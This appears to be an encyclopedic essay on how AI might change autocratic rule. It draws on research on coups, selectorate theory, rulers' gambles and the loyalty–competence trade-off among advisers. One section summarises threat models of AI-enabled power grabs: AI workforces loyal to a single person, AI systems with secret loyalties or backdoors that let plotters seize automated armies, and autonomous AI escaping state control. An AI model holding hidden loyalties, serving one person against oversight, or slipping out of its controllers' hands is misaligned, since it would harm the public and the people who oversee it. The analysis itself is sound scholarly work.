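# AI and authoritarian rule: more durable regimes or more erratic rulers?

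## Who an autocrat depends on, and the two predictions about AI

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. The ruler still needs other people to collect taxes, run the ministries, read informers' reports and, if ordered, fire on a crowd. Any of these people can do the job badly or refuse, and a few are in a position to overthrow the ruler. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of this work and may do much more, so political scientists and AI researchers have begun to ask what happens to autocracies whose rulers need fewer people.

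One prediction is that AI will make autocracies last longer, because a ruler who needs fewer people has fewer people who can bring him down. The other is that autocrats will make more erratic and more catastrophic choices, because the people who could bring a ruler down could also make him reconsider. Both predictions could come true, or both could fail if AI leaves rulers about as dependent on others as before or makes them dependent on somebody new.

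### The people a ruler needs

In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of economic research on dictatorship, Egorov and Sonin (2026) write that "no dictator rules alone." They describe autocratic rule as a series of trade-offs, in which whatever a ruler does to protect himself from one group tends to weaken his position with another. A competent subordinate is more likely to betray him than an incompetent one. Censorship keeps the public uninformed but also leads the government into worse policy. Money spent on loyalists cannot also be spent on the police.

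Those people fall into four groups. Advisers and officials tell the ruler what is going on and carry out his decisions. AI might take over their analysis, paperwork and perhaps strategic advice. Soldiers and police use force on his behalf, and autonomous drones and robots might one day do this instead. Taxpayers and workers fund the state and keep the economy running, but AI might do enough of their work that the state could fund itself from what machines produce. The ruler needs the wider public only to stay quiet. AI cannot replace the public, but it might replace the censors, informers and propagandists who keep it quiet.

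Some of these people matter far more than others. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik uses the term "ruling coalition" for the individuals who support a dictator and, together with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. His opening example is Bashar al-Asad, an eye doctor by training who became president of Syria in July 2000. Asad could not have governed alone, and his father had spent his last years assembling a coalition of old comrades-in-arms, business elites and officials of the ruling Baath Party to support his son. The regime also needed large numbers of conscripts, but an individual conscript was not part of the coalition.

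In Svolik's account, a dictator therefore has two problems. He has to keep down the majority he excludes from power, and he has to manage the allies he shares it with. Neither problem has a clean solution, because no court or other independent authority can enforce a bargain between the parties, and any of them may turn to violence.

### How autocrats fall

Svolik's data suggest that most dictators who are forced from office are not brought down by crowds of protesters. The data cover all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by unconstitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them lost power.

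| How the ruler lost power | Number of rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik's largest category, "coup d'état", covers any forced removal by an insider, military or civilian. It includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as well as the military officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966. Coups remain the most common exit even when Svolik excludes rulers who lasted less than a year, who might have been easy to remove.

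The numbers cover only rulers who fell, so they leave out those who died naturally in office. The categories also overlap more than they appear to in a table. Svolik's book presents Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania as the model case of a dictator defeated by the masses. In December 1989 a rally of roughly 100,000 people in Bucharest turned on him, and he ordered the security forces to disperse it. He fell because the protests spread and the army then refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. It is hard to separate the crowd's part in his fall from the army's. Egorov and Sonin add that even an uprising that never takes place can restrict a ruler, because he makes concessions for fear of it. The table doesn't capture that influence, so it probably understates the public's importance.

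Still, a ratio of more than three to one between insiders and the public is large. At least on the post-war record, ordinary citizens are the lesser danger to an individual ruler's survival, though most discussion of AI in autocracies concerns surveillance of them. He would gain more from technology that let him watch his generals and ministers, or do without them.

### Rulers who have already escaped their insiders

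A few autocrats freed themselves from the threat of removal by their allies long before AI. Under personalist rule, one person controls policy and appointments, rather than a party or the military as a body. In Svolik's account, such a ruler starts as first among equals, and his allies' only effective way to stop him from taking more than his share of power is to threaten to replace him. But a rebellion may fail, and failed conspirators can expect no mercy, so the allies may let a modest power grab pass. That makes the ruler a little stronger and the next rebellion a little riskier. After several rounds, the allies can no longer threaten him at all. Svolik calls the early condition "contested autocracy" and the end point "established autocracy". He expects few rulers to get from one to the other, since the allies might still rebel and win at every step.

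Joseph Stalin completed it with the purges of the 1930s. Historians of China see a similar change in Mao Zedong's rule: he listened to interests within the system until 1958 and overrode them afterwards. Rulers of this kind tend to stay in power for a long time (Fidel Castro ran Cuba for half a century), and their colleagues usually play little part in their leaving office. A stroke ended Stalin's rule, a foreign army ended Saddam Hussein's, and a popular uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's.

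These men are the closest historical examples of an autocrat whom AI has freed from his coalition, and much of the evidence on both predictions comes from studying them. The comparison is limited because Stalin still needed enormous numbers of officials and soldiers, though he had destroyed their ability to act together against him. AI might let a ruler do without them, which no past ruler could do.

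### Durability and erratic decisions

The prediction that autocracies will last longer is about durability, which can mean either leader survival, how long one person holds power, or regime survival, how long the system lasts. Khrushchev lost his office in 1964, but the Communist Party went on governing the Soviet Union for another quarter of a century. Insiders carry out most unconstitutional removals, and they often want to keep the regime and lead it themselves, so a leader can easily fall while the regime survives. A technology that protected rulers from their own colleagues would keep them in power longer, but it would not necessarily make their regimes last longer.

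The prediction about wilder choices concerns erratic decisions, meaning decisions whose results vary widely and include more disasters because nobody can stop or correct them. "Erratic" describes how much the results vary, and has little to do with how good they are on average. For example, one ruler's ten largest projects might all turn out passably, while another's lead to five triumphs and five famines. Their average results might be equal, but almost anyone would rather live under the first.

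A ruler can be erratic without being mad or cruel, and a cruel regime can torture people by the same routine for decades. A ruler who makes a disastrous choice may be reasoning quite well from what he has heard. Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a formal model of how autocracies degenerate, traces such choices to two conditions that typically occur together: the leader miscalculates, and better-informed subordinates have no chance of stopping him. The dictators in the model are rational and calculating but end up cut off from accurate information. The second condition connects erratic decisions to dependence, because a minister can object to a plan if the ruler needs him but is under pressure to praise it if he is easily replaced. Political scientists have formal accounts of this restraint, including the selectorate model, which relates a ruler's policies to the number of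 backers he has to keep satisfied.

Durability and the quality of decisions are separate scales, and autocracies vary widely on both. Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party was durable and fairly steady. The party governed for much of the twentieth century and replaced its presidents on schedule. Svolik saw something similar in China from Jiang Zemin's time, with leading bodies that met regularly under formal rules, although Egorov and Sonin note that Beijing has since eliminated restrictions on the paramount leader's power. Mao's China was durable and erratic. The Great Leap Forward, his forced industrialization and collectivization drive of 1958, led to one of the worst famines on record, but the regime survived. Pol Pot's Cambodia was erratic and fragile. His regime also survived its own collectivization drive, but a Vietnamese invasion overthrew it after less than four years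 in power.

The remaining regimes are fragile and steady. Famous examples are harder to find, perhaps because a ruler who loses office before doing anything dramatic gives historians little to write about. Such regimes are still plausible, because a coalition strong enough to veto a leader's worst ideas is also strong enough to remove him, and it may do so often.

If both predictions about AI are right, regimes will move towards the durable and erratic corner, where Mao's China sat. This is arguably the worst of the four for the people who live there, since a bad ruler makes large mistakes and stays in power to make more. But more erratic rule might also cause disasters that bring regimes down, which would offset some of the durability gained from AI.

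### Who expects what

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, makes the fullest case that AI could entrench a ruler. It argues that AI workforces loyal to a single person could replace soldiers, civil servants and eventually the coup's own supporters, giving the new ruler an "unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power". This assumes that governments and armies deploy AI that surpasses top human experts and can also run robots, which Forethought in April 2025 described as far beyond the systems of the day. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same argument, that non-democratic regimes could become more stable if AI that obeys the dictator performs the key functions of the state.

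In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought the argument to a much larger audience in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that most people have some limit to the cruelty they will take part in, whereas an autocracy that ran on AI would have no such limit. The four instruments that worry him match the groups above quite closely. Autonomous weapons would replace soldiers, surveillance and propaganda would suppress the public, and an AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", would replace advisers. He does not think a balance of power between states would help the people inside them, since each state could still repress its own population. The essay is a forecast by a man whose company builds the technology, and he acknowledges this awkward position by including AI companies in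 his list of dangers.

Neither text is mainly about the quality of a ruler's decisions, but both touch on it. Forethought warns that a ruler who had replaced even his closest allies with AI could act entirely as he pleased, and that atrocities could follow. Amodei's virtual Bismarck would presumably save its owner from some blunders. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) predict that machine learning will give rulers data that reflect their own prejudices, making their decisions worse and eventually leading to unrest. They expect the autocrat to be erratic and, in the end, fragile. They disagree with Forethought about how long he would last, and with Amodei about both that and how good his advice would be.

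AI could also make rulers less safe from the start. Forethought itself warns of secret loyalties, meaning AI systems built to serve a hidden master, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that plotters could seize an automated army through a backdoor or a cyberattack. Both works present these as threats to any government, including democracies, but an autocrat who had replaced his generals with software would face them too, since the engineers might betray him just as the generals might have. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that authoritarian states will become more insecure in the long run because autonomous AI will escape their control and leave them with a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens.

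Several writers in 2026 doubt that AI frees rulers from depending on other people. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that any system for spotting dissidents must either flag many innocent people or miss real opponents, and that local officials will keep doctoring the data it uses. They point to Iran, where AI-driven cameras did not stop millions of people from joining the uprising of January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, so it still depended on men who were willing to shoot. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), Lian argues that AI lets an autocrat see more, but he still needs henchmen to enforce his will, and they can shirk, defect or disobey.

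China is the hardest test for the doubters, since no state has invested more heavily in digital control. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that incidents of public dissent counted by the China Dissent Monitor have kept rising, and that the Communist Party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations. They admit that surveillance may be suppressing an unknown number of other protests. They also think AI does more for governments that are only now turning autocratic, because they can buy a ready-made version of the control system that China took decades to build.

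Other scholars do not pick a side. Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who study Chinese censorship, discussed Amodei's claim with the political scientist Rory Truex in the interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Roberts accepted that AI might ease the principal-agent problem in surveillance, where a government relies on watchers whose aims differ from its own. But she and Pan both expect citizens to adapt as they did to earlier technologies, and neither would predict who will gain. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, have evidence for each side. The average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They attribute much of the rise to AI, though the scores alone do not establish this. Over roughly the same years, protesters with smartphones drove out the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh.

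Much of this disagreement comes from writers describing different technologies. The doubters mostly describe cameras, content filters and risk scores that exist now, while Forethought describes AI that can do a general's job. Rising protest in China is decent evidence that present-day surveillance has not freed the party from depending on its public, but it is almost no evidence about the effects of a robot army. Forethought and Amodei have no real-world example of what they predict. Anastasopoulos and Lian do address more advanced AI, arguing that it will not rescue the autocrat because real dissidents are rare, citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials falsify the numbers. Rarity and evasion would be problems even for a very capable system, but falsified numbers would stop being a problem if AI replaced the officials, as Forethought expects.

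## How the threat of removal shapes a ruler's choices

A ruler who can lose office has to think about what the people around him will tolerate. Political scientists disagree about how the threat of removal affects his decisions. Some think it disciplines him, so a ruler who escaped it would do as he liked. Others think fear of losing power drives rulers to plunder their countries and start wars, so a more secure ruler would do less of both. If AI makes autocrats harder to remove, these theories lead to opposite forecasts of how they will govern.

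### The selectorate model

The best-known formal account of this discipline is the selectorate model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002). The model describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is the set of people with a recognized say in choosing the leader. In a democracy these are the voters, and in a one-party state or a military regime they are the people whose rank in the party or army lets them install or remove leaders. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. It is close to Svolik's ruling coalition, except that the model treats all its members as equals.

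In each period the leader has a fixed sum to spend. He can buy public goods, such as the rule of law or national defence, which benefit everybody, or private goods, such as monopolies and kickbacks, which go only to his backers. He keeps whatever he does not spend. A challenger then makes a rival offer, and the leader loses power if the challenger wins over enough of the leader's backers and assembles a winning coalition.

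The size of a leader's coalition determines whether private rewards or public goods are the better way to keep its support. In the paper's example, a leader has $1,000, enough to pay for a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If he needs 10 backers, he can give each of them $100 in cash instead, and they will prefer the cash. If he needs 100, he can give each of them only $10, and they will prefer the public good. At 50 backers, the two options are worth the same to them. The leader is equally selfish in every case, and the public does better when the coalition is large only because he cannot afford to bribe so many people.

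The size of the selectorate matters because it affects how risky it is for a backer to defect. A challenger can promise a backer anything, but once in power he will rebuild his coalition from the people he likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they are. A backer who defects therefore has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. If W/S is small, defecting is risky, and the leader can keep his backers loyal with smaller rewards.

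A simplified version of the model shows how cheaply. Suppose that the leader hands out only private goods, that his revenue is R in each period, and that backers value next period's money at a fraction δ of this period's. A challenger can offer to share out all of R at once, but afterwards he will spend no more than the present leader does. Backers are then indifferent between the two men when the leader spends

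m = R(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S).

With δ = 0.8 and 10 essential backers, the leader has to spend a third of his revenue on them if the selectorate has 20 members, but only about a fifth if it has 1,000. The formula also implies, as does the full model, that more patient backers get less, because they care more about the future places that a challenger cannot guarantee.

A leader can use whatever he does not spend on staying in power as he pleases. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mostly have theft in mind, but a leader could also spend the money on a war or a new capital city. His backers have little reason to object if the policy fails, since most of their rewards are private and keep arriving anyway. A ruler with a small coalition and a large selectorate is therefore free to make bad policy as well as to steal.

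AI could reduce S as well as W, so it would not necessarily push every autocracy further in this direction. A ruler who needs any 10 of 1,000 officers might replace them all with an automated force that only 20 engineers know how to run, 10 of whom he needs. His coalition would be the same size as before, but its members would be much harder to replace, and by the arithmetic above the share of his revenue he must pay them would rise from a fifth to a third. In the model, AI therefore helps the ruler only if it makes his remaining helpers easy to replace or lets him do without helpers altogether.

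In the model's equilibrium, the incumbent always survives, so the claim that leaders with small coalitions last longer rests on an informal argument. These leaders keep more money in reserve and can spend it on their supporters in a crisis. The basic version also has no revolutions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add them in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* and find that a threatened ruler may either suppress freedoms such as assembly or offer the public more, depending partly on where his revenue comes from.

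### How well the evidence supports it

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) provided the theory's main evidence by relating coalition size to dozens of outcomes across countries, from economic growth to measles immunization. Coalition size seemed to predict nearly all of them, even after the analysis controlled for how democratic each country was.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the analysis in *The Logic of Political Survival* did not actually control for democracy. Coalition size and democracy are closely correlated (0.8), so their effects are hard to separate. The book's analysis took each country's democracy score, subtracted the part that coalition size could predict, and used only the remainder as a control. This credits everything the two have in common to coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that the resulting estimate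 for coalition size is the same as if the analysis had left democracy out.

Clarke and Stone then re-ran the book's regressions with the actual democracy scores. Of 70 coefficients, 28 lost their statistical significance and another 5 were significant with the opposite sign. Larger coalitions had been associated with higher government spending in the original regressions, but were associated with lower spending in the corrected ones. The book had credited the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy than the smallest, a figure Clarke and Stone estimated was more than four times too high. The researchers who developed the theory replied that year, accepting the criticism of the method but reporting new tests that they said still supported the theory.

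Part of this dispute is about what it means to control for democracy. The theory's proponents replied to Clarke and Stone that democracy is itself a product of coalition size. If that is right, controlling for democracy removes some of the effect of coalition size. But the book claimed that coalition size matters beyond democracy, and Clarke and Stone's results do undermine that claim.

The data have a more basic problem for autocracies. The measure of W takes only five values and the measure of S only three, and the correlation between W and W/S is 0.99. No statistical test could use such data to separate the effect of a small coalition from the effect of replaceable backers, though these are different mechanisms and AI might move them in different directions. Most of the variation is also between democracies and autocracies, so little of it bears on what happens when a ruler who already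 depends on few people comes to depend on fewer.

Studies that follow rulers over time or look only at dictatorships are more useful here. Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski studied all the dictatorships that existed between 1946 and 1996 and, according to Egorov and Sonin, found that dictators facing a greater threat of rebellion made larger policy concessions and shared more of the spoils. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) find that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide and the larger the share of rewards they give as private goods. Two of the three helped create selectorate theory, so this is not an independent test of it. Still, it suggests that a technology that only lengthened rulers' time in office would make them worse for the public, although coalition size had a larger effect than time in power.

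Backers can also restrain a ruler before he takes office. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson that Egorov and Sonin summarize, a would-be ruler's lieutenants have no reason to believe he will reward them after he wins, so he has to accept limits on his authority to get their help. Their continued support depends on his respecting those limits. A ruler who could win and hold power with machines would not need this bargain.

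### Khrushchev's removal

Nikita Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 is a standard example of insiders removing a reckless leader. His colleagues, who had supported him against his rivals in the 1950s, called him back to Moscow from a holiday on the Black Sea, denounced his record and made him retire. In 1962 he had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and withdrawn them after a confrontation with the United States. That same year he had split the Communist Party's regional organizations into industrial and agricultural branches, which his successors reunited within weeks of his departure. The historian Alexander Titov, in a 2024 film on Khrushchev's downfall, describes a popular leader who became authoritarian, alienated his colleagues with rudeness and unexplained changes of policy, and took gambles that brought the world close to nuclear war.

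The threat of removal did not stop Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba, and he stayed in power for two years after the crisis. He knew his colleagues might turn on him, because a majority of the party's top body had tried to oust him in 1957. He had survived by appealing to the larger Central Committee, and then got rid of the ringleaders. Rulers often come out of such episodes stronger. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga studied military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003. He argues that a coup, whether it succeeds or fails, leaves insiders less able to coordinate for a while, which gives the ruler a chance to consolidate power.

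Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, uses newly available archives to dispute the usual view that Khrushchev's unpopular policies made his fall in 1964 inevitable. The plotters thought their move was highly risky, much depended on timing, and Khrushchev could have taken steps to defeat them. On this reading, his deputies had put up with broken promises and setbacks for years, and acted only when they feared he was about to end their careers.

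If Khrushchev's deputies removed him to protect themselves, the threat of removal disciplines rulers less than the standard account suggests. A leader who made equally bad decisions but left his colleagues' jobs alone might have stayed in power. A little more information could also have helped Khrushchev. His son had passed on a warning of the plot, but he did not act on it in time. Software that tracked his colleagues' calls and meetings would presumably have given him firmer evidence than a rumour.

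### The case for a secure ruler

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic argument that security makes a ruler behave better. He compared a roving bandit, who robs a village and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down and robs the same village every year. The roving bandit takes everything, including the seed corn, because he will not be there for the next harvest. The stationary bandit depends on the next harvest, so he takes only part of the crop, as a tax, and keeps other bandits out.

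A stationary bandit even gains from providing some public goods. If he takes half of what the village produces, he gets half the benefit of any improvement, so he will build a road that costs $1 million if it raises production by more than $2 million. A benevolent government would build it if it raised production by more than $1 million. The stationary bandit therefore builds too few roads, though still more than a roving bandit, who builds none.

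Olson's argument depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. A king who expects to be overthrown soon has the same incentive as a roving bandit to take what he can now, even if that reduces future output. Olson's account therefore implies that an AI system that protected a ruler from coups would lead him to plan further ahead and give him more reason to look after the economy.

The selectorate model reaches a different result because it centers on competition for office. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that Olson's formal model, written with Martin McGuire, derives the taxes and policies that would best serve a ruling group that nobody is challenging. In the selectorate model, the leader spends money on others only because a challenger might outbid him. In both models, more people benefit when power rests on a broader group, but only the selectorate model requires rivals for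 a ruler to behave well.

Olson's argument seems most convincing about theft and least convincing about large mistakes. A stationary bandit limits what he takes because he wants revenue and knows what will produce it. In 1958 Mao was about as secure as a ruler can be, and he launched the Great Leap Forward to raise production. His security gave him a reason to care about the harvests of the 1960s, but he was wrong about how to increase them. The argument also depends on the ruler living on what his people produce, which may stop being true if machines do most of the work.

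Insecurity might also make rulers more willing to go to war. Chiozza and Goemans argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* that the effect depends on how a leader expects to lose office. A leader who expects to lose an election or step down on schedule will usually keep his freedom and property, so he has little to gain from war and could lose a comfortable retirement. A leader who expects a coup or revolution may face exile, prison or death whether or not he goes to war, but a victory might save him. Political scientists call going to war in that hope "gambling for survival".

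Chiozza and Goemans tested the idea on more than 80 years of international conflict, treating regular loss of office and forcible removal as separate risks. Earlier work on diversionary war, the theory that leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad, had produced very mixed results. When researchers combined all kinds of removal, leaders at greater risk of losing office started fewer crises, not more. With the two risks separated, international conflict has little effect on a leader's chance of losing office by regular means but a significant effect on his chance of forcible removal, so only leaders who fear being forced out have much reason to gamble on a war.

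Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982 is the usual example, although historians disagree about how much domestic trouble drove the decision. The military government had just faced large protests over a failing economy. The invasion was popular at first, but Britain retook the islands in June, and the other generals removed the president, Leopoldo Galtieri, within days.

This is an argument for autocrats being secure, since most who are forced out fall to insiders rather than voters. If AI made coups and uprisings much less likely, it would remove the fear that leads to these wars. But the finding compares leaders who fear violent removal with leaders who expect a peaceful exit, and it does not show how an autocrat behaves when he expects never to leave power.

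### When a ruler takes a gamble

A simple calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a ruler is considering a gamble, such as a war or a crash industrialization programme, and staying in office is worth V to him. If the gamble succeeds, which happens with probability p, he gains G and is sure to stay in office. If it fails, he loses L and has a probability q of losing office as well. If he refuses the gamble, he may still lose office, with probability r, because an unpopular ruler can fall without doing anything new.

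The gamble is then worth pG − (1−p)L − (1−p)qV to him, and refusing is worth −rV. He gambles if

pG − (1−p)L > V[(1−p)q − r].

The left side is the gamble's value to the ruler apart from its effect on his hold on power. The right side is his expected loss from the added risk of removal, which can be negative if gambling is safer than doing nothing.

With p = 0.4, L = 2 and V = 40, a gamble with a large prize, G = 10, makes the left side 2.8. A gamble with a small prize, G = 2, makes it −0.4, so the ruler would never choose that gamble for its own sake.

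| Removal risk if the gamble fails (q) | Removal risk if he refuses (r) | Large prize (G = 10) | Small prize (G = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.02 | 0 | Gambles | Refuses |
| 0 | 0 | Gambles | Refuses |

The ruler in the top row is the most cautious. He is safe if he refuses the gamble, but his colleagues may well remove him if he takes it and fails. The ruler in the second row faces the same punishment for failure, but he also has a 20% risk of removal if he refuses. Gambling carries an 18% risk (a 60% chance of failure times a 30% chance of removal after failure), so he takes even the bad gamble because it slightly improves his chance of survival. This is the leader that Chiozza and Goemans describe.

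In the last two rows the ruler is secure, or nearly so. He turns down the small prize because he no longer needs a victory to save himself. But he accepts the self-indulgent gamble on the large prize, which the ruler in the top row refused, because he will not lose his job if it fails. He doesn't need complete security to do this. With r at zero, he accepts the large prize as soon as q falls below about 12%.

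The payoffs count only what the ruler himself gains or loses. A war that kills a million people may lower his payoff by only 2 if none of them is close to him, and the large prize may be a place in history that nobody else wants him to have. So a gamble that is attractive to him can be terrible for the country.

AI's effect depends on the ruler's starting position. If he is already struggling to stay in power, as in the second row, greater security can only reduce the number of gambles he takes. If he leads a stable regime whose senior figures would punish failure, as in the top row, greater security can only increase that number. Considering only the threat of removal, the forecast of more erratic rule is therefore more convincing for well-established autocracies with strong parties than for unstable ones.

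The value of office, V, is higher for a ruler who expects to be shot after a coup than for one who expects a pension. A higher V magnifies the right side of the inequality, which makes the ruler in the top row more careful and the ruler in the second row more reckless. If V were 400 instead of 40, the second ruler would accept a gamble with an expected loss to himself of almost 8.

The calculation assumes the ruler knows the odds. If his officials tell him what he wants to hear, he will overestimate p and may take gambles that a well-informed ruler in the same position would refuse.

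### When insiders want repression

Insiders can restrain a ruler, if unreliably, but they have their own interests and sometimes want him to be harsher. In *The road to repression* (2025), the political scientist José Kaire examines why more violence so often coincided with dictators opening their economies to private business and foreign trade. They often did so under pressure from the United States and international lenders. Many economists expected these changes to weaken dictatorships, because people who no longer relied on the state for jobs and credit would be freer to oppose it.

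Kaire argues that party officials and military officers stand to lose from reform, because a new business class or a stronger opposition might enter the system and dilute their influence. If these insiders are strong enough to threaten a coup, the ruler has to compensate them, which he can do by repressing the outsiders they fear. This lets him satisfy his foreign sponsors with reforms while keeping the insiders' support. As Kaire explains in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), Mexico's presidents repressed an opposition they had long tolerated to compensate the party elite for accepting reforms that threatened it. He also found that human rights abuses rose after liberalization in Malaysia and Senegal, and says that about half of all autocracies followed a similar course.

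The prediction applies only to some regimes, which makes it easier to test. *Compensating Autocratic Elites* (Kaire 2019), a statistical study of autocracies, found that liberalization went with more repression where insiders could credibly threaten to rebel. Where insiders were weak or disorganized, the ruler could liberalize without using repression to compensate them. So a threat of removal that might keep a ruler from starting a foolish war can also lead him to imprison more of his opponents.

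Kaire expected the effect to be especially strong for rulers who also feared prosecution abroad, for instance by the International Criminal Court. A ruler with nowhere safe to retire to will do more to keep his insiders satisfied. In the calculation above, he has a high V and is willing to use repression to keep r low.

Kaire's evidence is about economic reform, but in the 2026 interview he extends the reasoning to AI. New sources of wealth let a ruler bring in new allies and rely less on the old ones. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted AI companies aligned with Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If these companies produce a new elite whose success depends on Xi, he will be freer to act against established party figures. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this goes.

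On his theory, that room to manoeuvre could spare some of the regime's opponents, because Xi would no longer have to repress them to satisfy the old guard. But he could still repress them for his own reasons, and the old guard would no longer have the power to stop him.

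## Advisers and officials: loyalty against competence

A ruler who fears his subordinates can make himself safer by appointing less competent ones. An able minister spots trouble early and gets things done, but he also knows when the ruler is weak and which rivals to support. Political scientists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. Hannah Arendt wrote in 1951 that totalitarian rulers fill their governments with "crackpots and fools" because such people are the most reliably loyal. According to *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Vladimir Putin has put as many as seven of his former bodyguards into high government office. An AI system might be both able and obedient, so a ruler who had one would no longer have to give up competence to get loyalty.

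### Why an able adviser is the likelier traitor

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. The vizier is a minister who judges how dangerous the ruler's enemies are. A vizier who is better at this can also better tell which plot is worth joining. In their later paper on the invasion of Ukraine, Egorov and Sonin present the argument in a more general form that is easier to follow.

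In each period the ruler faces a challenger. If he is vulnerable, he loses power unless he takes a costly precaution. If he is safe, the precaution wastes money. He can't tell whether he is vulnerable, so he hires an adviser, whose judgement is correct with probability θ. An adviser with a θ of ½ is no better than a coin toss, and one with a θ of 1 is always right.

An adviser who believes the ruler is safe has no reason to lie. If he believes the ruler is in danger, he can say so, and the ruler will take the precaution, survive and pay him a wage, w. Or he can report that all is well and hope for a reward, R, from the victorious challenger. The risk is that he has misjudged the situation. If the ruler was safe all along, he stays in power, finds out about the lie and inflicts a punishment, π. The adviser therefore lies if

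R > w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ),

where q is the probability that the ruler is vulnerable.

A perfect adviser never misjudges the danger, so any reward above his wage is enough to bribe him. A poor adviser needs a much larger reward, because he knows he may be wrong about the danger and be punished for nothing.

To illustrate the ruler's problem with invented numbers, suppose he is vulnerable a fifth of the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 5. The rewards challengers would pay follow an exponential distribution with an average of 5, and the ruler cannot see what any particular adviser would get.

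| Adviser's accuracy (θ) | Reward above which he lies | Chance that the ruler falls | Chance of a needless precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 8.4% | 30.9% |
| 80% | 7 | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| 90% | 3.7 | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| 100% | 1 | 16.4% | 0% |

An adviser who is never wrong is the most dangerous to the ruler. One who is right 60% of the time hardly ever betrays the ruler, but misses real threats and raises a false alarm almost a third of the time.

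The ruler's best choice of adviser depends on how much he would lose by falling from power. If a fall would be three times as bad for him as taking a precaution, the 90% adviser is the best of the four. If it would be eight times as bad, he should hire the 80% adviser, because avoiding treachery matters more than avoiding waste. A ruler who expects to be executed after a fall therefore picks a less able adviser than one who expects a comfortable exile.

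A ruler can reduce the trade-off between loyalty and competence by appointing a council. If two advisers assess the danger separately, neither can count on the other to tell the same lie, so betrayal becomes riskier and the ruler can appoint more competent people. He will still choose less competent ones when he has more to lose.

One of the two economists later called the 2011 version a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how something works but is no use for precise forecasts. The adviser in the model can only help somebody else to power, which leaves out the obvious danger that he will try to take it himself. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model that includes this possibility. Still, the trade-off between loyalty and competence seems to exist in practice. Egorov and Sonin cite five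 empirical studies that confirm it, four on China and one on Kenya.

### How repression drives out competence

The model so far covers a single choice of adviser. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* repeats that choice over a ruler's whole career and adds a decision about repression, defined as executing a defeated rival.

After each struggle for power, the winner either kills the loser or spares him. A rival who is spared can come back as the next challenger. If the winner kills him, a new challenger has to emerge, which may take a while, so the immediate benefit of repression is a chance of a quiet period.

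Once a ruler has a record of killing rivals, anyone who overthrows him has good reason to kill him, since the ruler would do the same if he returned to power. He also has no reputation for mercy left to protect, so he keeps killing. Because he now has far more to lose by falling, he chooses loyalty over competence, as in the earlier example.

Egorov and Sonin call the result "degenerate autocracy", a regime that is both repressive and badly advised. It can always sustain itself, because a ruler who expects to be killed whatever he does gains nothing by sparing anyone. Under some conditions a milder autocracy is also possible, in which rivals spare one another and rulers can risk having good advisers. Nineteenth-century Mexico was somewhat like this. Of its 54 leaders, 17 held office more than once, and General Santa Anna came back at least five times. A country can also move between the two.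 If a ruler with a record of killing dies of natural causes, his successor and the next challenger may have no such record, and the cycle of killing can stop.

Francisco Franco's Spain is only an apparent counterexample. In 1957–59, two decades into his rule, Franco let technocrats carry out the reforms that led to Spain's economic boom. Egorov and Sonin point out that repression had fallen drastically beforehand, so he had less reason to fear competent people.

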